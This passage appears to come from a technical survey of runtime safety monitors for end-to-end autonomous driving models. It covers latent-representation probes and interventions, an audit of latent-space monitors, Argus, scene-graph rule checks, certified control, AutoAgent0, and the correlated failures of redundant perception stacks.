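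Two features of the test limit how far the result extends. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. The speed was also recorded from a human driver who could see the road, so if that driver had started to brake for the pedestrian, the speed and acceleration inputs already reflect her presence. In a closed-loop test, the car's speed follows from the model's own earlier plans, so the inputs don't contain a human driver's reaction to her.

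To test whether perception matters more in harder scenes, Weng and colleagues selected 686 moments in which the car turns or changes lane. Over the whole validation set, a model that used only the car's own motion had a collision rate of 0.20%, against 0.17% for PARA-Drive. On the selected moments, the motion-only model's rate was 0.94% and PARA-Drive's was 0.14%. Reliance on the cameras therefore has to be measured in scenes where the right plan depends on what they show.

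Driving models built on language models can have the same weakness. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested one such agent by cropping and adding noise to its input images, swapping them for a contradictory scene, or removing them altogether. Based on the results, the paper called the agent's planning ability "effectively visually inert".

When part of the input is hidden, a large change in the plan is harder to interpret than a small one. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) points out that hiding part of a trained network's input both removes information and produces a kind of input that was absent from training. If the plan gets much worse on blank images, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information, so a realistic edit to one object is a better test.

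### Changing the latent representation

The most direct test alters the internal numbers that the planner reads and leaves everything else alone. Take a linear probe that reports a score *s* for "person in the lane". It computes *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the representation, *w* a list of learned weights and *b* a constant. An engineer who wants the probe to report the value *t* can make the smallest change to *h* that achieves this:

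h′ = h + ((t − s) / |w|²) · w

Suppose the probe gives a score of 3 with the pedestrian in the lane and −3 with the lane empty. The engineer sets *t* to −3, runs the planning layers on *h′* and compares the new plan with the old one. If the original plan braked and the new one doesn't, the planner was using information along the direction the probe reads. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, since any large enough disturbance will alter the plan. A variant called activation patching avoids inventing values by copying in the real internal values from a matching scene without the pedestrian.

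The edit must change the representation that the planner takes as input. In the design behind *NTR* (2026), the network compresses each camera image into a few scene tokens, which are the planner's only access to the images, so a probe on those tokens has the same image information as the planner. In a network with several routes from camera to plan, an edit on one route may leave information about the pedestrian intact on another, so an unchanged plan does not prove that the planner ignored the pedestrian. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* describes a related difficulty. A frozen planner trained on the network's final layer may be unable to use information from an early layer, even though that layer contains it.

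Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, report the most complete intervention study of this kind on a driving model. They built a planner that takes one front camera's view, the car's past motion and a route instruction, proposes 50 paths and picks the one with the best score. All the information for planning passes through a single vector of 384 numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder to re-express this vector as a combination of a few active features out of a large set.

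An image-editing model turned green traffic lights red, or added stop signs or pedestrians, while the car's past motion and route stayed the same. In one example, a red light changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. The researchers noted which features reacted to each edit, then increased those features one at a time and reran the planner to see whether it braked harder. Braking changed in the direction the image edit suggested in 61% of these interventions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment positive but moderate, and acknowledge that some features that respond to the image do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking. This result is discouraging for monitoring, because a feature's response to pedestrians is weak evidence that it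 drives the brakes.

They also measured how much each input contributes to the variation in the features by combining 9,000 images with different route instructions and motion histories. The image accounted for 14.3% directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. Route and motion history explained the remaining two thirds without the image. This planner uses its camera, but a monitor could get most of what the planner's internal vector encodes from route and motion history, without access to the network. All the tests were open-loop and used one small research model.

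Holtz and colleagues hid the outer 20% of the feature grid on each side from a trained planner, without retraining it, and tested it in closed loop. The driving score rose from 66.9 to 71.8 and the share of routes completed successfully from 36.4% to 41.4%, while the average open-loop error, measured on recordings, stayed at 1.45 metres. The mask applied only to the planner, so the detection head still read the whole grid. The two systems therefore drove differently even though their decoded perception was identical.

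Holtz and colleagues attribute this to how each part reads the grid. A detection head looks at the cells around each candidate object, whereas the planner can draw on every cell. Their maps of the planner's attention weights show spikes on distant or hidden areas and, in one scene, almost no weight on oncoming traffic. In another scene, the weights were high on a red traffic light, but the car drove through it. Attention maps are therefore a poor substitute for an intervention.

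### An audit of monitors that read the latent representation

A monitor may gain nothing from reading a representation even if the planner uses it. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this on VAD and on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images.

The researchers trained a small network to predict whether a plan would fail. Its input was the 512 numbers of VAD's planning representation, which combine what the model has computed about other road users and the map. A second network of the same design received only 24 numbers that any monitor could obtain from outside the model: nine for the car's motion, three for the driving command and twelve for the plan's six waypoints. A third received both sets. They trained all three on the nuScenes training scenes and scored them once on the validation scenes.

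The audit used several definitions of failure because the most common one, average displacement from the human path, favours a monitor that takes the plan as input. Displacement is calculated from the plan, so the 24-number monitor already has one of the two paths being compared. Two of the other definitions depend on geometry that this monitor does not receive. One is whether the planned path comes within a metre of a road user's actual position, and the other is whether the car's outline touches the road boundary where the human's did not. The table gives each monitor's AUROC.

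| Definition of failure | Planning representation | Car's motion, command and plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Displacement above 2 m, or a collision the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Sideways error above 1 m at three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not listed |
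| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The 24 outside numbers did better than the network's internal representation, although the representation's 0.868 looks strong on its own. Adding the representation to the outside numbers brought no improvement distinguishable from chance under any definition of failure. Under the combined definition of displacement or collision, 31.4% of the validation plans failed. Discarding the riskiest fifth according to the representation lowered the failure rate among the rest to 20.0%. Using the outside numbers instead lowered it to 17.1%, and using both lowered it to 17.6%.

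The result depended on the choice of baseline. On the same combined definition, the car's motion and the command scored 0.753, and the plan and the command scored 0.815. The representation scored 0.844, so anyone comparing it with either pair alone would have concluded that internal access helps.

Neither monitor did well on road users. At an AUROC of about 0.70, average precision was 0.23, compared with 0.13 for random scores. A more complex monitor that read the vectors for the 32 most confidently detected road users reached an AUROC of only 0.697. The outside numbers contain no information about other road users, so their equal score probably reflects a general pattern, such as slow driving in dense traffic. Boundary contact was easier to predict, perhaps because it depends more on speed and curvature, which can be read from the plan.

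The direction result is misleading in a different way. The driving command alone, which indicates little more than left, right or straight, scored 0.795. Wrong headings are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. If 300 of 1,000 turning plans fail and 90 of 9,000 straight ones do, a monitor that outputs 1 for every turn and 0 otherwise would have an AUROC of about 0.85 without distinguishing good turning plans from bad ones. When Advani and colleagues scored only strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance.

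LaneSegNet showed the same pattern. A monitor that used the network's internal features predicted poor lane geometry with an AUROC of 0.780, and one that used only the predicted lanes reached 0.825. A monitor that used both reached 0.811.

Advani and colleagues note that they studied only two models and that their monitors were small networks, which might miss patterns a larger one could find. Combining the separate monitors' scores in a second stage also gave no clear gain. The VAD data are open-loop, which may make the outside numbers look more useful than they are, because the car's motion again comes from a human driver reacting to the scene. Advani and colleagues also did not test adding decoded boxes and forecasts to the outside numbers. Boxes and forecasts gave RiskMonitor much of its advantage, but Xiong and colleagues did not compare it with a monitor that had only the car's motion,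 command and plan, so it remains open whether decoded objects add to that baseline.

A representation can predict failure without adding anything to what is visible from outside the model. Let *Y* be failure, *Z* the representation and *X* everything visible from outside. A probe with a good AUROC shows that P(*Y* | *Z*) differs from P(*Y*), but justifying internal access requires P(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) to differ from P(*Y* | *X*). The first difference can exist without the second in VAD because its planner receives the car's motion and produces the plan, so *Z* and *X* overlap heavily.

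A monitor that compares decoded objects with the plan can be less useful when the planner relies on those objects. If the planner makes full use of a decoded pedestrian's position, the plan already reflects it, and reading it again adds little. The comparison is most valuable when the planner does not use the position, because the position is then new information. Poor results in a reliance test therefore weaken a safety argument built on good perception, but they can strengthen the case for the monitor.

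### What to run before relying on a decoded signal

The builder should first trace which internal values reach the object head and which reach the planner in the version that will run in the car. A plan-only model such as *GGDriver* has no object head, so the builder must train a probe. *GGDriver*'s scoring head reads the image patches along each candidate path through a fixed geometric mask, and the builder should check whether that mask covers a pedestrian 3 metres to the side.

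The next test uses pairs of scenes that differ in one object, with the car's past motion held fixed. For the van scene, one version contains the pedestrian and the other doesn't. The builder records whether the decoded output changes and whether the plan changes, using many pairs for each type of object that matters.

| Decoded output | Plan | What the builder can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The planner may use the decoded information; an edit to the representation can test this |
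| Changes | Does not change | The planner ignores the object; a conflict check is useful, but good decoded perception is no evidence of a good plan |
| Does not change | Changes | The planner uses something the head misses; expect missing objects in the check even when the car reacts |
| Does not change | Does not change | The network shows no sign of the object; only an outside signal can help |

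Where the decoded perception and the plan both change, the builder should edit the representation along the probe's direction and make random edits of the same size as a control. This takes little computation because only the planning layers need to run again.

A learned monitor also needs a comparison between two versions, one trained on the car's motion, the command and the plan, and the other on the same inputs plus the decoded signal. The builder scores both on the same moments. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole drives, as Advani and colleagues did. Turns and straight driving need separate scores. If the gain from the decoded signal disappears within each group, the signal mostly indicated which manoeuvre the car was making.

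The paired scenes and the comparison should then be repeated in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's speed no longer reflects a human driver's reactions. Retraining the driving model can change what the planner relies on, so each new version needs the same tests, even if its perception scores are unchanged.

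## Checking the plan against a separate perception system

A separate perception system builds its own object list from the sensor data, so it can detect a pedestrian even when the driving model shows no sign of having detected one. The monitor checks the plan against that list and doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a buyer can add it to a compiled model without the supplier's help.

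*Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (Zhang, Grieser et al., 2020) describes an early monitor for a black-box driving network. The network turned lidar readings directly into drive torque and steering angles for a model vehicle. Because it had learned the safety rules only implicitly, from examples, an added component checked predefined rules while the vehicle drove. When the vehicle broke a rule, this component chose a strategy for bringing it to a safe state.

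### From sensor data to a takeover

Wang and colleagues developed the idea for full-size driving models. Their monitor, Argus, works in seven steps on frames from a simulator that runs at 20 frames a second.

1. Detect the surroundings. BEVFormer, a network that merges several camera images into a top-down view, supplies the position, speed, heading and size of each road user.
2. Predict motion for the next 3 seconds. Vehicles follow a simple physical model, pedestrians keep their current speed and heading, and static obstacles stay put.
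3. Enlarge the boxes to allow for prediction error. The car's own box grows steadily to 130% of its size by the end of the 3 seconds, and other vehicles' boxes grow to 200%. Pedestrians' boxes are 50% larger from the start.
4. Intersect the boxes with the plan. Argus looks for the earliest frame in which the car's box overlaps another one, and marks a hazard if this collision has not moved further into the future since the last check.
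5. Filter over time. A buffer holds the last five results, and four hazards among them trigger a takeover.
6. Take over. A rule-based fallback replaces the model's plan.
7. Hand back. Argus keeps checking the model's new plans during the takeover and returns control after 20 safe frames in a row, which is one second.

The physical model in the second step is the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a vehicle as if it had two wheels:

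dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan(δ) / L, dv/dt = a

Here *x* and *y* give the position, θ is the heading, *v* the speed, δ the steering angle, *a* the acceleration and *L* the vehicle's length. For its own car, Argus takes δ and *a* from the plan. For other vehicles, it calculates them from the change in speed and heading between two successive frames. This calculation is sensitive to noise, because a jump of 0.5 metres per second in a detector's speed estimate over a twentieth of a second appears as an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. The buffer in the fifth step absorbs some of these errors.

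Argus also treats a red light or stop sign as a virtual obstacle in the lane and removes it once the car has stopped there. Another buffer records when the car stands still for no valid reason, since a stationary car can also be in danger.

In the van scene, suppose BEVFormer detects the pedestrian as soon as she appears. Argus enlarges her box from 0.6 to 0.9 metres and finds an overlap about two seconds ahead. Four hazardous frames take 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 2.2 metres. The car then has about 20 metres left and needs 10 to stop.

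That calculation assumes a new object list in every frame. On the graphics cards that Wang and colleagues used, the monitor took about 365 milliseconds per frame, nearly all of it to run BEVFormer. At that rate, a real car would need about 1.5 seconds to get four results, travelling about 16 metres in that time, and would hit her. A builder with slow perception must therefore act on fewer confirmations. In a tuning test with UniAD on ten routes, however, triggering on a single hazardous frame cut takeover precision from 67% to 30%.

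### What Argus prevented

Wang and colleagues ran TCP, UniAD and VAD with and without Argus on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of hazardous situation. They repeated the tests with perfect perception, meaning object data taken directly from the simulator.

| Driving model | Driving score alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception | Collisions per km alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception |
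|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 44.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 43.3 | 67.0 | 71.5 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions of all three models, but UniAD still had 4.9 collisions per kilometre on these difficult routes and completed only 40% of them without a violation. Perfect perception removed just one of those 4.9 collisions. The others must have come from the motion forecasts, the fallback or situations that Argus's rules do not cover.

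The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 150% in driving score, but this combines two benchmarks. The average gain was 54% on Bench2Drive and 247% on 20 much longer CARLA routes, where the percentage was high because all three models started with scores below 1 out of 100. UniAD's score on the long routes rose from 0.50 to 2.11, a gain of 322% but only 1.6 points. No model completed any of these routes, with or without Argus, so the Bench2Drive result is the better guide.

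The benefit also varied by situation. Argus raised UniAD's success rate in emergency braking from 20% to 65%. In one illustrated case, which closely resembles the van scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle at night. UniAD alone hit her at about 5 metres per second, but with Argus it stopped in time. Overtaking improved much less, and not at all for TCP and VAD.

Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if a violation followed within 3 seconds. By this count, 64% of the takeovers were necessary, and a takeover preceded 94% of the violations. With perfect perception, these figures rose to 69% and 97%, so nearly a third of the takeovers were unnecessary even without errors in the object list. Such counts are hard to make in closed loop because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have shown it was necessary.

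### The brakes that the fallback assumes

The fallback plans a path around static obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a formula for following another vehicle:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²], where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

In this formula, *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* the speed at which the gap closes. The desired gap *s** depends on a minimum distance *s*₀, a time margin *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and a comfortable braking rate *b*.

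Argus sets *b* to 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. A road car can brake at roughly 8 to 10 on dry asphalt, and at less on a wet road. A high *b* makes the model keep smaller gaps and brake later. At 72 km/h, the desired gap to a stationary obstacle is 22.5 metres, but a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Argus also sets *a* to 11 metres per second squared, which would take a car from standstill to 100 km/h in 2.5 seconds.

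The braking limit matters less at low speed, and UniAD was moving at only about 5 metres per second in three of the four cases the paper illustrates. Wang and colleagues varied the buffers and box sizes but not the braking limit, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with realistic brakes. By comparison, Xiong and colleagues limited braking to 6 metres per second squared when they tested RiskMonitor.

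In a test with UniAD on ten routes, there were 12.3 collisions per kilometre when the fallback followed only the nearest vehicle ahead, and none when it also braked for any road user on a predicted collision course. But the fallback can brake only for road users that BEVFormer detects. If BEVFormer misses a pedestrian, the monitor raises no alarm, and the safety guarantee that Wang and colleagues claim for Argus does not apply, because it assumes accurate perception.

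### Checking driving rules on a scene graph

Traffic law contains many rules that a collision check does not test, such as keeping a distance or giving way. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) point out in *The SGSM framework* that such rules refer to vehicles and pedestrians, but the car receives images and point clouds. Their framework, introduced in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2024), extracts a scene graph from the sensor data, with road users and lanes as nodes and relations such as "is in" or "is ahead of" as links. Engineers then write rules about the graph in a small dedicated language.

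In the van scene, the graph might link the pedestrian to the car's lane and record that she is less than 10 metres ahead. A rule could require the car to brake whenever this pattern appears. The monitor needs only the graph and the model's control output, so it works on a closed model. In one evaluation, the framework checked driving models such as TCP against nine rules from Virginia's driving code.

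Some rules depend on the order of events, such as the rule that a car must stop at a stop sign before it enters the junction. *Scene Flow Specifications* extends scene-graph monitors to rules of this kind. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) expresses the rule itself as a graph, which the monitor compares with the graph of the current scene to get a true or false verdict. According to the paper, this comparison method still needs a suitable replacement for use while driving.

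A scene graph makes a rule easy to read and audit, but errors in the graph can make the verdict wrong. If the extraction step misses a pedestrian, the graph satisfies the rule and the monitor raises no alarm. The limits in the rules also determine whether an alarm comes in time. A rule that takes effect at 10 metres leaves the system no time to react, because the car needs all 10 metres to stop.

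### A small checker for sensor evidence

Argus and the scene-graph monitors rely on a large neural network that nobody can fully verify. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue that this problem affects every conventional monitor. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), honest (intervening only when there is a real risk) and sound (preventing accidents across a wide range of typical conditions). A monitor that is both honest and sound needs sophisticated perception, which makes it too complex to verify. A simpler monitor, such as radar-based emergency braking, may brake too late to prevent a crash.

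Their alternative, certified control, requires the main system to submit a certificate with every proposed action, containing sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to submit but can't alter them. A small checker then decides whether the evidence is sufficient, which doesn't require complex software even though choosing the right readings may.

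For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of lidar points, each showing that the line from the sensor to the point of reflection was clear. The checker requires points across the width and height of the lane, with no horizontal gap larger than a set size. In the published setting, this rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres and wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres. At 96 metres, which is the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour, the check would rule out a car but not a motorcycle.

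Chow and colleagues tested the checker on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the remaining points because they still covered the lane. When they altered the controller to wrongly filter out thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, this left a gap in the evidence and the checker rejected the certificate. The checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificate.

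In the van scene, the allowed gap at 25 metres would be about 24 centimetres. The pedestrian is 60 centimetres wide, so leaving out the points that hit her would not hide her. However, she starts outside the lane and the check does not predict motion, so it would reject the plan only about 1.15 seconds after she appears, when she has entered the lane and the car's front is 10 metres away. Braking any later would not work, so a real system would need an extra margin.

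Lane markings are harder to certify because their meaning is a social convention. In the second example, the certificate contains the camera image and the proposed lane lines, and the checker tests whether the lines are parallel, correctly spaced and visible in the image. On recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or hidden by queuing cars. A third version adds lidar points to test whether the lines lie on the ground. This addresses cases where a car steered towards a concrete barrier, presumably because it mistook reflected sunlight for a lane line.

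Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, extended the evidence to whole objects. The controller groups the lidar points into objects, and the checker runs five tests:

- neighbouring points in an object are close together;
- they move at compatible speeds;
- every cell of a grid in front of the car contains at least one point;
- points labelled as ground lie at ground level;
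- no object is within the stopping distance, given its speed and the car's.

In a CARLA scene modelled on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the last test failed for the crossing bicycle, and this failure would have triggered emergency braking. The checks do not yet allow for sensor noise, and they can't detect when the controller splits one object into several.

Certified control does not transfer directly to an end-to-end model that outputs only a plan, because the model produces no certificate. Chow and colleagues also assume that a logical safety argument can justify the main controller's design, and they contrast such a controller with end-to-end learning. An engineer could instead have the separate perception system build a certificate for the model's plan. That system could be as complex as necessary, because the checker would reject inadequate evidence. Neither paper tested this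 arrangement, and both studies were small.

### AutoAgent0 and six alternatives

A monitor that stops the car at every alarm prevents collisions but may never reach its destination. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper from October 2026, examines both sides of this trade-off. Its detector comes from BridgeDrive, another driving model, and uses lidar and radar as well as a camera. A rule-based verifier then scores each candidate plan:

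score = C · D · P · (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK) / 12

The factor *C* is zero if the plan leads to a collision with a vehicle within 1.5 seconds or a pedestrian within 3 seconds, or within a longer period if the car needs more time to stop. *D* is zero if the plan ends off the road, and *P* is zero if the plan comes too close in time to hitting a pedestrian. The terms in brackets reward time to collision, progress and lane keeping. The verifier rejects any plan that scores below 0.43. Besides perception, it depends on a detailed map for lane information.

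If the verifier rejects every candidate, a vision-language model picks one of fifteen manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle. The same verifier must approve the resulting path before the car follows it.

The researchers tested each part on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of ordinary and altered routes. They used SparseDriveV2, a recent end-to-end model.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
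|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking when no plan passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected object lists as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier prevented most collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a blocked car often just stopped. Correcting the object list, by comparing the sensors and having a vision-language model review disagreements, reduced collisions further and raised the success rate. With recovery manoeuvres, the car completed more routes, but collisions nearly tripled because it now tried to drive around obstacles.

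The researchers also compared the full system with six other monitors around the same model, using the same detector on 160 routes, each driven once.

| Monitor | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 63.8% |
| Safe-distance rules (RSS) | 69.5 | 55.6% |
| Optimised speed along the planned path | 67.7 | 48.8% |
| Optimised speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% |
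| Alarm when the model's candidate scores are close together | 67.6 | 46.3% |
| Language model chooses a place to stop (AESOP) | 51.0 | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 61.3% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% |

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances. All six alternatives completed fewer routes than the driving model alone. In one example, the system that optimised speed braked for an obstacle but stayed behind it until time ran out. This may not show up in a driving score, because a stalled car still gets credit for the distance it has covered.

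The comparison probably understates how well the alternatives perform. The AutoAgent0 paper used its own implementations of them, and a correction took effect only if it scored higher than the original plan under AutoAgent0's own verifier. In one scene with crossing animals, the verifier rejected the RSS monitor's braking correction, and later braking did not prevent the collisions. An RSS monitor in a car would normally have the authority to brake.

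A larger problem is that the vision-language model took a median of 4.2 seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and the simulator paused while it did so. A car at 40 km/h travels about 46 metres in that time. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay. The verifier takes a median of only 79 milliseconds to check a batch of plans, so a car could use it with simple braking as the immediate response.

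### How independent is the second system?

A second system with its own network weights can still miss what the driving model misses. In *AutoAgent0*, the two systems are not fully separate when BridgeDrive drives the car, because much of the detector that checks it comes from BridgeDrive. The monitor raised BridgeDrive's success rate only from 85.0% to 90.3%, compared with a rise from 32.0% to 69.0% for UniAD. Shared perception may explain little of this difference, since BridgeDrive was already a much stronger driver. Still, the BridgeDrive result isn't evidence for using a separate perception system.

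The driving model and the separate perception system can fail together if they share sensors, network designs or training labels. If both use cameras, low sun can blind both. Argus runs BEVFormer on camera images, and Hu and colleagues built UniAD's top-down view with BEVFormer's encoder, so Argus and UniAD share a sensor type and a network design. If both networks are trained on labels that omit overturned trucks, both can learn to ignore them.

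Using two types of sensor isn't always enough either. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a "dependability cage" in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. This is a set of monitors around a driving system that check for faulty behaviour and unfamiliar situations. Their monitor compares object lists from a camera and a lidar camera, but only inside a safety zone that depends on the car's speed and steering.

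The monitor was tested on a stationary model car in three scenes. When only the lidar camera detected a wooden pedestrian inside the zone, the monitor reported an inconsistency. It correctly reported none when the pedestrian stood outside the zone, or when both systems detected a traffic light. However, both systems used the same compact detection network, YOLO Nano, and took distances from the same lidar camera. The monitor also treats two empty lists as consistent, so it reports no inconsistency if both systems miss the pedestrian.

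The cost of shared failures is easy to calculate. Suppose the driving model and the separate system each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Now let β be the share of each system's misses that they have in common. With a miss rate *p*, the probability that both miss an object is

P(both) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

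For β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The total is about 1 in 9,900, roughly 100 times higher than if the misses were independent.

| Arrangement | Objects per joint miss | Time between misses at 1,000 relevant objects a day |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 1,000 | 1 day |
| Two systems, 10% of misses in common | about 9,900 | 10 days |
| Two systems, 1% of misses in common | about 91,000 | 3 months |
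| Two systems, independent misses | 1,000,000 | 2.7 years |

At β = 0.1, misses common to both detectors account for more than 99% of the joint miss rate. If β stays the same, cutting each detector's miss rate tenfold lowers the joint rate only tenfold, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the misses were independent.

Bad weather can make both systems miss the same object even if they share no parts or data. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in thick fog, where each system misses 1 object in 20, and each misses 1 in 2,000 the rest of the time. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each condition. Each system's average miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. In fog, however, both miss the same object 1 time in 400, which brings the overall rate of joint misses to about 1 in 40,000. That is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two averages. Testers should report miss rates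 separately for each condition. Adding a different type of sensor helps only if it works better in the condition that impairs the first.

Testers can't count the objects that a plan-only model misses, but they can collect the moments when its plan ran into a real road user, and measure how often the separate system also failed to raise an alarm. The rate of unprotected failures is then

P(plan fails and no alarm) = P(plan fails) × P(no alarm | plan fails)

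The second factor has to be measured on the model's own failures. A detector's average miss rate on ordinary driving is a poor substitute, because the plan may fail in the scenes that are hard for every detector. With Argus, 5.8% of the violations occurred without a takeover beforehand, compared with 3.0% when perception was perfect. Errors in the separate perception system therefore account for about half of the violations that Argus missed.

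## Running a second driving stack in parallel and choosing between the two

A separate perception system gives the monitor a list of road users. A second driving stack also plans how to drive around them, so the monitor can compare two complete plans. This suits a model that outputs only a plan, because both plans have the same form.

The two stacks have to differ. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of test drives that attributed 14% of the test drivers' takeovers to a fault and 69% to a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system worked as designed but the design could not handle the situation. Two copies of one network share every insufficiency, so they agree even when both are wrong. A stack that perceives and plans differently can expose such errors, but it also drives differently when nothing is wrong. The difference alone does not show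 which stack has failed, or whether either has.

### Two safe plans for the same stopped van

A van has stopped in the car's lane, 55 metres ahead, and no traffic is coming the other way. The car is travelling at 11 metres a second. Stack A's plan moves the car 3 metres to the left within three seconds and passes the van at constant speed, with about a metre of clearance. Stack B's plan brakes gently, at 1.2 metres per second squared, and stops the car just under 5 metres behind the van. Both plans are safe, but their positions for the car after three seconds are about 6 metres apart.

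If both stacks decide to pass but B moves only 1.8 metres to the left, B would clip the van's corner, even though the two plans are never more than 1.2 metres apart. A threshold low enough to catch this collision would also raise an alarm at the harmless 6-metre difference. If both stacks failed to detect the van and drove straight at it, the distance between their plans would be zero.

Averaging the two safe plans would be dangerous because the midpoint path, which runs 1.5 metres to the left, reaches the van after about six seconds and still overlaps it by 40 centimetres. The system therefore has to choose one of the two plans for the car to follow.

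### An alarm on the distance between plans

In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection* (2024), Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer tested this kind of comparison on a research vehicle at the Technical University of Munich to detect corner cases, meaning rare and unforeseen situations. A modular stack built on the open-source software Autoware drove the car while an end-to-end network, TransFuser++, ran alongside it. By design, a disagreement between the two could only slow or stop the car.

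The network learned first in CARLA, by imitating a rule-based driver that had access to the simulator's own data, and then from real drives by a human. Kaljavesi and colleagues compared the stacks in two ways. The sideways score adds the largest and the average lateral gap between the two paths:

Lat(t) = max |lat_mod − lat_e2e| + mean |lat_mod − lat_e2e|

Both parts have a weight of 1 because the researchers did not have enough data to tune the weights. For speed, the network picks one of four classes rather than outputting a number: no danger, braking may soon be necessary, brake for a pedestrian, or brake at once. The monitor raises an alarm when the class moves towards danger but the modular stack's target speed does not fall.

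The sideways comparison detected no genuine corner case in the test drives. The two stacks' paths stayed close on ordinary stretches, including bends. But when the modular stack correctly moved out to pass a parked vehicle, the network kept to the middle of the lane, which could have set off a false alarm. Kaljavesi and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's rule-based driver, which could not steer around obstacles, so the network never learned to do it.

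The speed comparison did better. In one run, a pedestrian entered the road from a partly hidden position and the modular stack did not react correctly, so the safety driver braked. The network had switched to a more dangerous class during those seconds, and an alarm based on it could have prevented a collision. But the paper illustrates each comparison with a single selected scene. It mentions missed corner cases and false alarms without counting them, so it shows that the method can work but does not estimate how often.

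Because the speed rule responds only to changes in the class, it stops raising alarms once the class has settled at "brake at once", even if the car is still driving on. It also counts any reduction in target speed, however small, as a response.

The two stacks were less independent than their designs suggest. They used the same front camera and two lidars, and the network received lidar data that the modular stack had already processed. The box labels for the network's real-world training came from the modular stack's detector. If that detector consistently missed an object, the network would have learned from labels that left it out.

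### A veto on plans that leave a safe envelope

A veto tests a plan against a condition, so it makes no difference that the second stack would have chosen another manoeuvre. The best-known condition is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems. For a car following another in the same lane, RSS sets this minimum gap:

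d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Here *v*_r is the speed of the rear car and *v*_f is the speed of the front car. The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at up to *b*_max. The rear car responds after a time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b*_min or harder until it stops.

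Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to regulators. With illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 6 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared, and both cars travelling at 11 metres a second, the gap is 5.5 + 0.25 + 12 − 7.6, or about 10.2 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change from the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
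| None | 10.2 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 11.7 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 16.2 m |
| The front car is stationary | 17.8 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 18.5 m |
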